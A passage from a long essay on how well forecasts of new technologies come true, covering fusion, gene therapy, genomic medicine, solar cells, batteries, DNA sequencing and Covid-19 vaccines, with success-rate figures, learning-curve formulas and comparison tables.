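Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that the company's chief executive said in August 2026 that SPARC was about 80% complete. Shankland (2026), the company's head of content, writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that the company expects to start operating SPARC in the coming months. Engineers have tested 13 of the main magnets and found that they perform consistently. The company argues that a *Q* above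 1 should be comfortably within reach because it designed the machine for a *Q* above 10.

That is the company's own argument, but SPARC's physics is less speculative than Helion's, since JET reached about two-thirds of break-even in 1997. If SPARC succeeds, it would be the first magnetic machine to achieve a *Q* above 1. It will not generate electricity, so a later plant would still have to demonstrate fusion power.

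Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to TechSpot. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, and he expects a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. If he is right, useful fusion power will have taken about 95 years from Bhabha's speech, nearly five times as long as Bhabha expected.

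## Gene therapy and genomic medicine: from laboratory finding to treatment

Medicine has a count of the ideas that scientists tried and abandoned, because they publish their first findings and regulators list the treatments they approve. No such count exists for fusion or new materials.

### What became of 101 promises

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) searched six major journals for laboratory research published between 1979 and 1983. It found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

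Only 27 of the ideas had reached a published randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the new treatment. Nineteen had at least one favorable trial, five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use. The base rate after about 20 years was 5% for a licensed treatment and 1% for wide use. These figures are rough because there were so few successes. With a standard margin of error, the licensed share could be from 2% to 11%.

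Most ideas that dropped out did so early. Those that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. Ideas from articles with an industry author moved into human testing about eight times as fast as the others. Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises* that companies mostly develop research they have been involved in from the start, though they may also have picked the better ideas.

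He also questions whether the promises were sound. Biologists of the time often studied one or a few molecular pathways, while most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If he is right, many of these ideas could not have worked however well companies and hospitals developed them.

Two of the three researchers later measured the time between the first description or patent of a substance and a very highly cited article reporting that it was an effective treatment. Their 2008 study, described in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, found a median of 24 years. The median was 17 years for treatments whose benefits held up in later research and 44 years for those that later studies contradicted or weakened. The second group included substances such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they saved lives.

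Like the averages for new materials, the 24-year figure leaves out ideas that failed. It also depends on which events mark the start and end of the delay. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few measured the same thing.

### Where candidates drop out

A candidate treatment usually has to work in animals first, but success there is a weak guide to whether it will work in people. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a comparison of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human trials had protected the animals' brains no better than those that did not.

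A 2026 review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, covered 1,257 studies of sudden injuries in small rodents and found that 20% had led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs from those trials whose outcomes were known, three won approval as new drugs for the condition tested, and four more did so with caveats. Another 29 had approval only for a different condition.

Human trials then run in phases. The pass rates below, for 2014 to 2023, come from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

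| Step | What it checks | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | Signs that the treatment works, in more patients | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | Benefits and side effects in a large group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | The evidence, and whether the factory can make every batch the same | 91.8% | 67 |

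The chance of getting from the first human trial to approval is the product of the four rates:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

A candidate that has reached phase III has a much better chance, about 50% (0.550 × 0.918). How much to discount a medical forecast therefore depends on the stage the treatment has reached.

These rates count each pairing of a drug with a disease, so a drug tried against five diseases counts five times. Some candidates drop out because the company no longer expects to make money from them. The overall rate was 10.4% in a 2014 analysis and has since fallen, partly because companies look for signs of benefit as early as phase I and give up sooner. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found that success rates were holding steady but that development times had matched their longest of the past decade. Successful candidates take an average of 10.5 years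 to go from phase I to approval, according to BIO (2021), the American biotechnology trade association.

### Gene therapy since 1990

Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a gene, or alters the copy they have. In the classic method, a virus that can no longer cause disease carries the new gene into the cells.

The first approved gene therapy trial began in September 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors took white blood cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old girl who could not make an enzyme that her immune system needed. They added the gene for the enzyme to the cells and returned them to her. She did well, but she kept taking the enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

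In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, received the highest dose of virus given in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The virus set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

Soon afterwards, doctors in Paris restored immune function in children born with almost none. This was the first clear demonstration that gene therapy could treat a disease, about ten years after DeSilva's treatment. But in 2002 one of the children developed leukemia because the virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it beside another gene that drives cell growth, and more cases followed.

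The geneticist Francis Collins, who led the public effort to read the human genome, wrote in Global Agenda (2003) that gene therapy would probably re-emerge to play a significant role in treating some diseases, once researchers found safer ways to deliver genes. He was right, though he gave no date against which to judge his timing. European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012, but hardly anyone bought it and its maker let the approval lapse. In 2017, American regulators approved their first gene therapies, 27 years after the first trial. Norman, in *Clinical development success rates for durable cell and gene therapies*, counts 30 approved in the United States since then, including treatments made from modified cells.

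Some gene therapies now do better in trials than ordinary drugs. Immune cells reprogrammed to attack cancer have a 17% chance of going from phase I to approval, against 5.3% for all cancer treatments, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *New analysis by Tufts NEWDIGS shows that durable cell and gene therapies*. The alliance is a trade body, and the two figures cover different years, but the gap is large.

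The gene-editing method CRISPR moved faster. It uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program where it cuts, and British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in late 2023. That took eleven years, well under the 17-year median. Casgevy's developers could build on decades of work with blood stem cells, and they chose sickle cell disease, whose genetic cause scientists already understood.

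### Approved treatments and treated patients

Even approved gene therapies have reached few people. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* reports that many treatments have seven-figure prices and only a few have sold strongly, even when insurers pay. BioMarin withdrew its gene therapy for hemophilia after weak sales.

Casgevy shows why uptake is slow. Doctors collect stem cells from the patient's blood and send them to a factory, which edits a separate batch for each patient. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear out the old marrow, receives the edited cells and spends weeks in the hospital. The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics CTX310 cuts triglycerides 63% in Phase 1b data* (2026) carries a headline about quarterly Casgevy sales of $99 million. At the American list price of $2.2 million, that is about 45 patients a quarter, or 180 a year. Discounts and lower prices abroad would raise the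 number somewhat, but about 100,000 people have sickle cell disease in the United States alone.

Gene therapy has therefore reached some of the milestones but not all of them. Casgevy works and some patients choose it, so there has been a demonstration and a competitive product for a few rare diseases, although the product came late. Gene therapy is still not widely used.

It could come from treating common diseases, an idea that Joyner and Paneth (2019), two critics of genomic medicine, described as largely abandoned but that companies have since taken up again. In an early trial, a single infusion of the CRISPR treatment CTX310 cut LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, by an average of 53% a year later, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics' CTX310 shows durable lipid cuts at one year* (2026). In a second group, of ten patients, it cut triglycerides, another blood fat, by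 63%. These effects are large, but by Chancellor's figures, a treatment entering phase I has a 6% chance of approval if it is for heart disease and 15% if it is for a metabolic disorder. CTX310 has done better than a typical candidate at this stage, but it still has to pass phase II, where more candidates fail than in any other phase.

Researchers have also moved toward treatments designed for a single person. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a deadly metabolic disorder with a gene editor designed to correct his mutation. BioPharma Dive reports that the team made the editor in a few months and that it appeared to be safe and to work as intended.

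This was hard to repeat because each new mutation counted as a new product, which needed its own trials and application. On October 27, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way around this. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes the proposal as a framework for treatments that serve different groups of patients with the same disease. A company could describe a family of editors in one application and change the guide RNA to suit each patient. The chief executive of Beam Therapeutics expects each new version to need about 10% of the usual development work, according to *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). As of mid-November, no version had gone through such a review, so the 10% is still a projection, as the price of chlorella was in 1951.

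### Collins's predictions for 2010

In 2000, when scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, Collins made six predictions for 2010. Ten years later, as director of the NIH, he reprinted them word for word in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) and judged that all six had come true "with some caveats".

| Prediction for 2010 | Position in 2010 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | On sale for more than a dozen, though many predicted little | On time, read literally |
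| Ways to reduce risk for several of these | Closer screening for people at high risk of breast or colon cancer, for example | On time |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Little effect on most patients' care | Reached in a smaller form |
| Genetic testing of embryos before implantation is widely available and fiercely debated | Many fertility clinics offered it, and the debate continued | On time |
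| A US ban on genetic discrimination | A 2008 law covered health insurance and employment | On time |
| Unequal access, especially in the developing world | Access was unequal | On time |

Five out of six is an excellent score, but none of the six predictions required a new drug or a cure, and the last required only that an existing problem continue. Doctors could already test for inherited risks of breast and colon cancer in 2000.

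Whether the first prediction came true also depends on its wording, and by the 2003 wording it came true only partly. In *Global Agenda*, Collins had written of "validated" tests for as many as a dozen common conditions. By 2010 he had taken a consumer test himself and described many of its predictions as having limited clinical validity and utility.

Collins had also given a more vivid forecast in a 1999 lecture. He imagined John, a 23-year-old smoker who visits his doctor in 2010. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that his genes make him six times as likely as other people to get lung cancer. The news persuades him to quit. Drugs chosen to suit his genes bring his risk of heart disease down to normal.

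Joyner and Paneth compared this with what had happened by 2019. Nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six. A combined analysis of 18 studies did not support the idea that learning about genetic risks changes people's behavior. John presumably already knew that smoking itself raises the risk of lung cancer at least twentyfold. The prediction about his appointment gets the grade "not reached".

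At the time, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out that the scenario assumed the necessary data would exist by 2010, even though there was little investment in the studies that could supply them.

### Hundreds of genes instead of ten

The main reason John's tests did not arrive was a mistaken assumption about biology. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian reported in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that researchers expected five to ten genes, and perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. Researchers also expected to begin finding genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years. They found such genes on schedule, for macular degeneration in 2005 and for diabetes by 2007.

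Joyner and Paneth write that diabetes, heart disease and depression are each linked to many hundreds of genetic variants, which together explain only a small part of who gets ill. If 500 variants shared a disease's inherited risk equally, each would account for 0.2% of it, and a patient would learn almost nothing from a test for one of them. Wade (2010) wrote in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* that after a decade of work geneticists were "almost back to square one" in their search for the inherited causes of common illnesses.

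Sequencing costs fell about 14,000-fold in ten years, but cheaper sequencing could not remove this obstacle. The treatments that people expected from it did not improve as dramatically.

The forecasts for 2020 were bolder than the list for 2010, and did worse.

| Forecast for 2020 | Position in 2020 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests guide the use of many drugs as standard practice (Collins and colleagues) | Routine for some cancer drugs and a few others | Reached in a smaller form |
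| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension, mental illness and many other conditions (Collins and colleagues) | New cholesterol drugs based on a genetic discovery, but few for the diseases named | Reached in a smaller form |
| A molecular profile of every tumor, with treatment to match (Collins and colleagues) | Common for some cancers, but only a minority of patients had a matching drug | Reached in a smaller form |
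| A sixfold rise from about 500 drugs (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | The FDA approved roughly 640 new drugs from 2001 to 2020 | Reached in a smaller form |

Collins said in 2000 that a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years, or by 2020 at the latest. In 2010 he told HealthDay, in *Human genome turns 10*, that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away, which moved the latest date to 2030. As with fusion, the latest date was still 20 years away after ten years of work. He also wrote that year, in *A genome story*, that he expected a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes", so no delay could prove that forecast wrong. Denny and Collins (2021) made new forecasts in *Precision Medicine in 2030*, which are not yet due.

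Collins has a reasonable defense. He told Big Think that nobody who understood how a basic discovery reaches the clinic could have expected the genome to overturn medicine in a year or two. He had not promised that himself, and his 2010 review called the effects on clinical medicine modest so far. But the defense does not cover his scenario about John, a hypothetical patient, because he set it in 2010, the same year as that review.

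His critics also set too hard a test. Joyner and Paneth object that the genome project had no visible effect on life expectancy. Suppose a gene therapy gave 40 extra years of life to 1,000 of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year. Average life expectancy would rise by about four days, too little for anyone to notice in the national figures. Life expectancy is a fair test of the promise to transform the treatment of common diseases, but it is almost useless for judging treatments for rare ones.

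### Whether "late but real" is a failure

Early predictions about gene therapy got the date wrong, which hurt people who had to act on it. A treatment in 2017 was often too late for a family that had heard in 1990 that gene therapy was coming, and an investor who needed a return within ten years lost money. But people who concluded after Gelsinger's death that gene therapy would never work were also wrong, and a government that stopped funding research for that reason would have given up treatments that now exist.

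A base rate that records only success or failure by a deadline hides the difference between a technology that arrives late and one that never arrives. If Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had included gene therapy among their promises, it would have been a failure when they stopped counting in 2002. A forecast needs separate corrections for whether a technology will arrive and when, as the forecast for Kahneman's textbook did. Gene therapy's slow progress is a reason to expect an AI prediction to come true later than forecast, but a much weaker reason to conclude that it never will.

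Gene therapy eventually succeeded, but that doesn't show that patience is usually rewarded, because most of the 101 promises did not succeed. For years, their supporters could also have said that they were only late. Human trials help to distinguish late technologies from failed ones. Gene therapy had patients in trials throughout its worst decade, whereas 74 of the 101 promises had no published randomized trial after about 20 years.

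## Solar cells, batteries, sequencing and Covid-19 vaccines: what the punctual technologies had in common

Solar cells, lithium-ion batteries, DNA sequencing and Covid-19 vaccines all improved or arrived faster than many experts expected. A base rate drawn only from late technologies, such as algal food and fusion, makes a new forecast look less likely to come true than it is.

### Solar power

A solar cell turns light directly into electricity, and manufacturers wire cells together into flat modules. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82.

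Governments plan climate policy with the help of computer models of the energy system. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 projections from nine modeling teams with what happened to the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, the difference becomes very large:

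| Yearly fall in cost | Share of the 2010 cost left in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% |
| 6% (faster than every projection) | 54% |
| 15% (actual) | 20% |

Official projections of installations were also too low. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that figure in 2016, 14 years early.

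The modelers were cautious because their models minimize the cost of supplying energy, so a technology that gets cheaper as people build more of it can take over the whole system within a few simulated years. To prevent this, the teams limited how fast solar power could spread and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) describes the same systematic underestimation for the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. The teams called their results projections rather than forecasts, but a government that relied on the average projection would have planned for solar power at nearly four times its actual cost in 2020.

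But solar power had badly missed an earlier target. In 1975 the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which also wrote the 1976 fusion plan, aimed for modules at $0.50 per watt by 1985. That is about $2.17 in 2013 dollars, a price that modules reached only around 2010. The wait was about 3.5 times as long as promised, much like the wait for fusion. The government also cut both programs' budgets.

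### The learning curve

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright published a study of airplane manufacturing. He had found that the cost of an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relationship is now called Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and *b* determines how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). For a 20% fall per doubling, 2^(−*b*) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative output has grown 1,024-fold and the cost has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level.

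Another ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $12, but the producer would have to make more than a million units to get there. Costs therefore tend to fall quickly in a young industry, which can double its total output in a year or two, and slowly in a mature one.

A simpler rule generalizes Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. It assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much people produce. The two rules give the same forecast if output grows at a steady rate. According to Way and colleagues, the energy supplied by solar cells grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, doubling every 1.9 years. If cumulative output grew at that rate and costs fell 20% per doubling, costs would fall 11% a year. Farmer and Lafond report that module costs have fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980.

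### How well the curves predict

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. The researchers fitted each formula to the earlier years and compared its forecasts with later costs, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to costs that are already known. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

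The errors grew with time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The forecasts could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two after 11 years and five after 21.

The outcome for 2020 was mixed. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from large solar plants at about two-thirds of the household figure, which implies 4 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency's average for new large plants that year was 5.7 cents, well within the range. Rooftop systems in the United States still cost more than 12 cents without subsidies, because installers' costs for labor, permits and sales had not fallen as fast as module prices.

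Farmer and Lafond ran a similar test with 53 technologies. They repeatedly took a few years of past data and used only that to forecast the costs that followed, up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted.

They also derived a formula for how fast the errors should grow. If *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, then roughly:

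average squared error ∝ *t* + *t*²/*m*

The first term comes from unpredictable events that accumulate over time, and the second from estimating the trend with limited data. Errors are measured on a logarithmic scale. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes, the formula gives 20 + 400/5, or 100. With 33 yearly changes, it gives about 32. The typical error is the square root of this value, so it is a little over half as large with 33 changes as with five. Real errors grew with time at about the rate the formula gives.

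These impressive results apply only to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 with no statistically significant fall in cost, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. They judged this from each technology's full record, including the years their test forecasts were supposed to predict, so a forecaster working at the time would not have known which to remove. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

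Nuclear power would have been an expensive mistake, because the cost of its electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold over the period that Farmer and Lafond plotted. For decades, experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. Such a test could not include graphene transistors or fusion plants, because nobody has sold them for long enough to create a price record.

Wright's law also requires a forecast of output. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested it on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that it worked reasonably well, but they assumed that future output was known. A real forecaster has to predict output too. Even a successful product eventually runs out of new buyers, and its cost then falls more slowly because output is growing more slowly.

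The curve also doesn't prove that experience makes things cheaper. Manufacturers may learn from making more modules, but people also buy more modules when the price falls for some other reason. Lafond and colleagues point out this possibility and cite research that found large improvements before companies had produced much. This matters less for predicting a price than for deciding whether to subsidize production. If manufacturers learned nothing from production, a government that bought extra modules would not make later ones cheaper.

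Even forecasts based on past trends have underestimated how fast clean energy costs would fall. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues that compared expert judgment with Wright's and Moore's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate the fall in costs. Extending Farmer and Lafond's trend of a 10% decline a year from 2013 gives a solar module price of about 27 cents per watt in 2024, but by the end of that year modules were selling for around 10 cents per watt on the world market.

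### Batteries and DNA sequencing

Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991. Owners of cameras, phones and laptops would pay a high price for a small, light battery, so manufacturers had years of sales before they could make one cheap enough for a car.

Electric cars had a false start in the meantime. In 1990 California required large manufacturers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 zero-emission. Regulators dropped that requirement in 1996, largely because the batteries were not ready.

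By 2009 expert opinion on batteries had become too cautious. A committee of the US National Research Council expected battery packs for plug-in hybrid cars to become about 35% cheaper by 2020 and saw limited potential for dramatic reductions. The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell by 89% between 2010 and 2020, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Learning curves forecast costs better. When Way and colleagues applied their version of Wright's law to past battery data, most later costs fell within its 95% range.

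DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, improved even faster. The Human Genome Project was due to finish in 2005 and finished in April 2003. In 2004 the US National Human Genome Research Institute began funding research to cut the cost of sequencing a human genome to $1,000 within about ten years. In January 2014 Illumina announced machines that it said could do this. The institute still estimated the cost at about $1,200 in late 2015, so the forecast was on time by Illumina's figure and slightly late by the institute's.

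The cost of sequencing fell faster than that of any other technology Farmer and Lafond studied, by about 57% a year on average, but it also fell the most erratically. The table uses the institute's figures for the cost of a genome and extends one period's trend by four years.

| Period used for the trend | Average fall per year | Forecast four years later | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 35% | $1.3 million in 2011 | $7,700 |
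| October 2007 to October 2011 | 82% | $8 in 2015 | $1,200 |

The forecast for 2011 was about 170 times too high, because laboratories had switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The forecast for 2015 was about 150 times too low, because that switch could happen only once. Smooth trends predict poorly when one method replaces another, and the error can go in either direction.

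### Vaccines in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. That spring Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease scientist, repeatedly said a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Many scientists thought this was optimistic. Vaccines usually take around ten years to develop, and the record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine approved in 1967.

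In June 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine specialists when a vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States. The specialists' typical best guess was around September 2021, and their typical earliest date was June 2021. British regulators authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, 2020. American regulators followed on December 11 and authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later. All American adults were eligible for vaccination by April 19, 2021, about five months before the specialists' best guess.

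Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. Cells use it to make the virus's spike protein, and the immune system learns to recognize that protein. Most of the difficult research was finished before 2020:

- In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into a mouse's muscle made the muscle produce a protein.
- In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of the RNA's building blocks stopped it from triggering harmful inflammation. They shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2023.
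- By 2017 researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found how to hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to see.
- In 2018 regulators approved the first drug that used fatty particles to carry RNA into cells.

Money also saved time, as companies overlapped steps they would normally have taken one after another and governments paid for doses and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The pandemic shortened the trials too, because infections were common enough for cases to accumulate quickly. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo, and its main result came from 170 cases of Covid-19. There were 162 cases in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as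 many people or ten times as long to record as many cases.

The low success rate of medical research was less of an obstacle than it appeared, because so many teams were trying. About 50 Covid-19 vaccines were in human trials by the end of 2020. If each had independently had the same 6.7% chance of success as an average drug entering trials, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been 1 − 0.933⁵⁰, or 97%. The chances were not independent, since almost all the vaccines targeted the spike protein and could have failed together. But a forecast that *some* vaccine will work should still be discounted much less than a forecast that a particular one will.

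Several candidates failed. Merck abandoned its two in January 2021. The German company CureVac also had an mRNA vaccine, but it left out Karikó and Weissman's change and used a lower dose. It prevented only 48% of cases. Vaccination was also slower than promised, even after there were working vaccines. American officials had expected 20 million people to receive a first dose by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million did.

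The search for an HIV vaccine is a more serious warning. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty-two years later there is still no approved HIV vaccine. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, whereas most people's immune systems clear the coronavirus, which gave researchers good reason to think a Covid-19 vaccine could work.

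### Forecasts made after the slow years

The forecasts that proved too slow came long after the technologies were first demonstrated. Bell Laboratories had shown a practical solar cell 56 years before the projections for 2010–2020. Lithium-ion batteries had been on sale for 18 years when the National Research Council committee made its forecast, and mRNA had worked in mice 30 years before the pandemic. By contrast, Homi Bhabha predicted fusion power before anyone had built a machine that came close to producing it, and magazines were promising chlorella for the masses within three years of the Cambridge pilot.

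Solar power fell behind the target set in 1975 but ran ahead of the projections for 2010. So "punctual" partly describes a stage in a technology's life rather than the technology itself. Gene therapy also looks much more punctual when judged by a forecast from 2015 than by one from 1990. But some technologies never have a fast stage. Chlorella has been on sale since about 1960 and has never become a cheap source of protein.

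### Small units and simple designs

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by the size and cost of a single unit, from small household devices to power stations. Technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates, and those with cheaper units tended to spread faster.

Small units could get cheaper faster than large ones because supplying the same capacity takes many more of them, which gives their makers more doublings of total output. A gigawatt of solar power requires about 2.5 million modules of 400 watts each, whereas a single large nuclear reactor can supply the same capacity. Producing that first gigawatt therefore involves about 21 doublings for modules and none for reactors. Even if the cost of a module fell by only 5% with each doubling, it would end up at about a third of what the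 first one cost.

Wilson and colleagues also looked at cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with the size of a hydroelectric, nuclear or other thermal plant but to fall with the size of a solar or wind farm. Building a larger solar farm mostly means repeating the same steps more times.

Unit size explains only about a third of the variation in learning rates, and unit cost explains only about a fifth of the variation in how long a technology took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market.

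Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, propose two such traits, the complexity of a design and how much it has to change for each site or customer. They compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works. Schmidt explains in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, a podcast interview with the journalist David Roberts, that complexity depends on how much changing one part affects the others, as well as on the number of parts. A phone has many parts, but its owner can fit a larger battery of the same voltage without changing anything else. Longer blades on a wind turbine put more strain on the rest of the machine, which may break unless engineers redesign it.

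Solar modules are simple and almost identical everywhere, so an improvement in one factory can soon appear in millions of modules. Biomass plants have to suit the local fuel. Nuclear plants are complex and partly built to order, and an engineer with a better idea may wait years for a new plant to try it in.

A simple product can still be difficult to make, which may help by leaving more room for improvement. Schmidt says that most of the progress in solar modules came from manufacturing improvements, such as slicing silicon more thinly and wasting less of it. Making a module takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers can improve each one, whereas making a stone axe takes about five steps and leaves little to learn.

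Research suggests that fusion plants would become cheaper slowly even if they worked. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich expect costs to fall by 2–8% each time the number of plants built doubles, according to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*. Earlier studies assumed 8–20%, which the team found was much faster than the evidence supports. After ten doublings, a plant would still cost 43% of the original amount at a rate of 8%, or 82% at a rate of 2%. Starting from a single plant, ten doublings would require 1,024 plants, more than twice the number of fission reactors now operating. These estimates may be unreliable, since Samadi's review of research on electricity costs found that experience curves do not appear useful for explaining cost changes in large, highly complex technologies.

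### Ten cases compared

The table sets the four fast cases beside six slow ones. Several entries are judgment calls, and "rival" means whatever buyers were already using.

| Case | Time per trial | Cost per unit built | Custom construction | Known mechanism | Early paying users | Established rival | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algal food | Days to months | High for ponds | For each site | Yes | Drink maker, health-food shops | Soybeans, cereals | Light |
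| Graphene electronics | Days to weeks | Low for a sample, high for a chip line | Little | Yes | Few | Silicon | Light |
| High-temperature superconductors | Weeks for tape, years for a cable | High | For each cable or magnet | Only partly | Laboratories | Copper, niobium alloys | Light |
| Molecular assemblers | No device to test | Unknown | Unknown | Only in calculations | None | Ordinary factories | None yet |
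| Fusion power | Years | Billions of dollars | For each machine | Yes | None for electricity | Other power plants | Moderate to heavy |
| Gene therapy | Years | Very high per patient | Often for each patient | For some diseases | Patients with rare diseases | Often none | Heavy |
| Solar cells | Days to weeks | Low | Little for modules | Yes | Satellites, remote sites | Coal, gas | Light |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Weeks to months | Low | Little | Yes | Makers of cameras and phones | Nickel batteries, gasoline | Light |
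| DNA sequencing | Days | Low per run | Little | Yes | Research laboratories | Older sequencing methods | Light for research |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Months | Low per dose | None | Largely | Governments | None | Heavy, but fast |

None of the seven features separates the fast cases from the slow ones perfectly. Chlorella trials were quick because researchers could grow the algae in days, but a laboratory tank could not show what algae from an acre of ponds would cost. Vaccine trials took months, but they tested exactly what people needed to know. Regulation was also an imperfect guide, since graphene transistors did not reach the market despite light regulation, while the vaccines did so under heavy regulation.

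Neither a lack of established rivals nor a known mechanism is enough to make a technology arrive on time. An established rival slows a new product, but solar cells and batteries both overtook one. Gene therapies for rare diseases often had no rival and still took decades. Physicists understood fusion well enough to raise its triple product steadily for 25 years, but they didn't produce a power station. Companies sell superconducting tape even though physicists still disagree about why the ceramics in it superconduct.

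Wilson and colleagues give exceptions to their rule about small units. Cars are fairly small but spread slowly, because they needed new roads and changed how people lived. Nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulfur from power-station smoke both spread widely, with strong government support, even as they became more expensive to build. Small unit size therefore seems to predict falling costs better than it predicts wide use.

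Early paying users may matter less than who would buy next. The first buyers of solar cells ran satellites and would pay very high prices. The next buyers were the owners of remote sites without a power line, then German and Spanish households with generous subsidies, and finally power companies. Each group paid less than the one before, but enough to keep the factories growing. Yakult paid about $2 per pound for chlorella, but the next large market was cheap protein, which soybeans supplied for a small fraction of that price. No group of buyers would pay a price in between. A forecaster in 2000 who expected cheap solar power therefore had to expect the German subsidies too.

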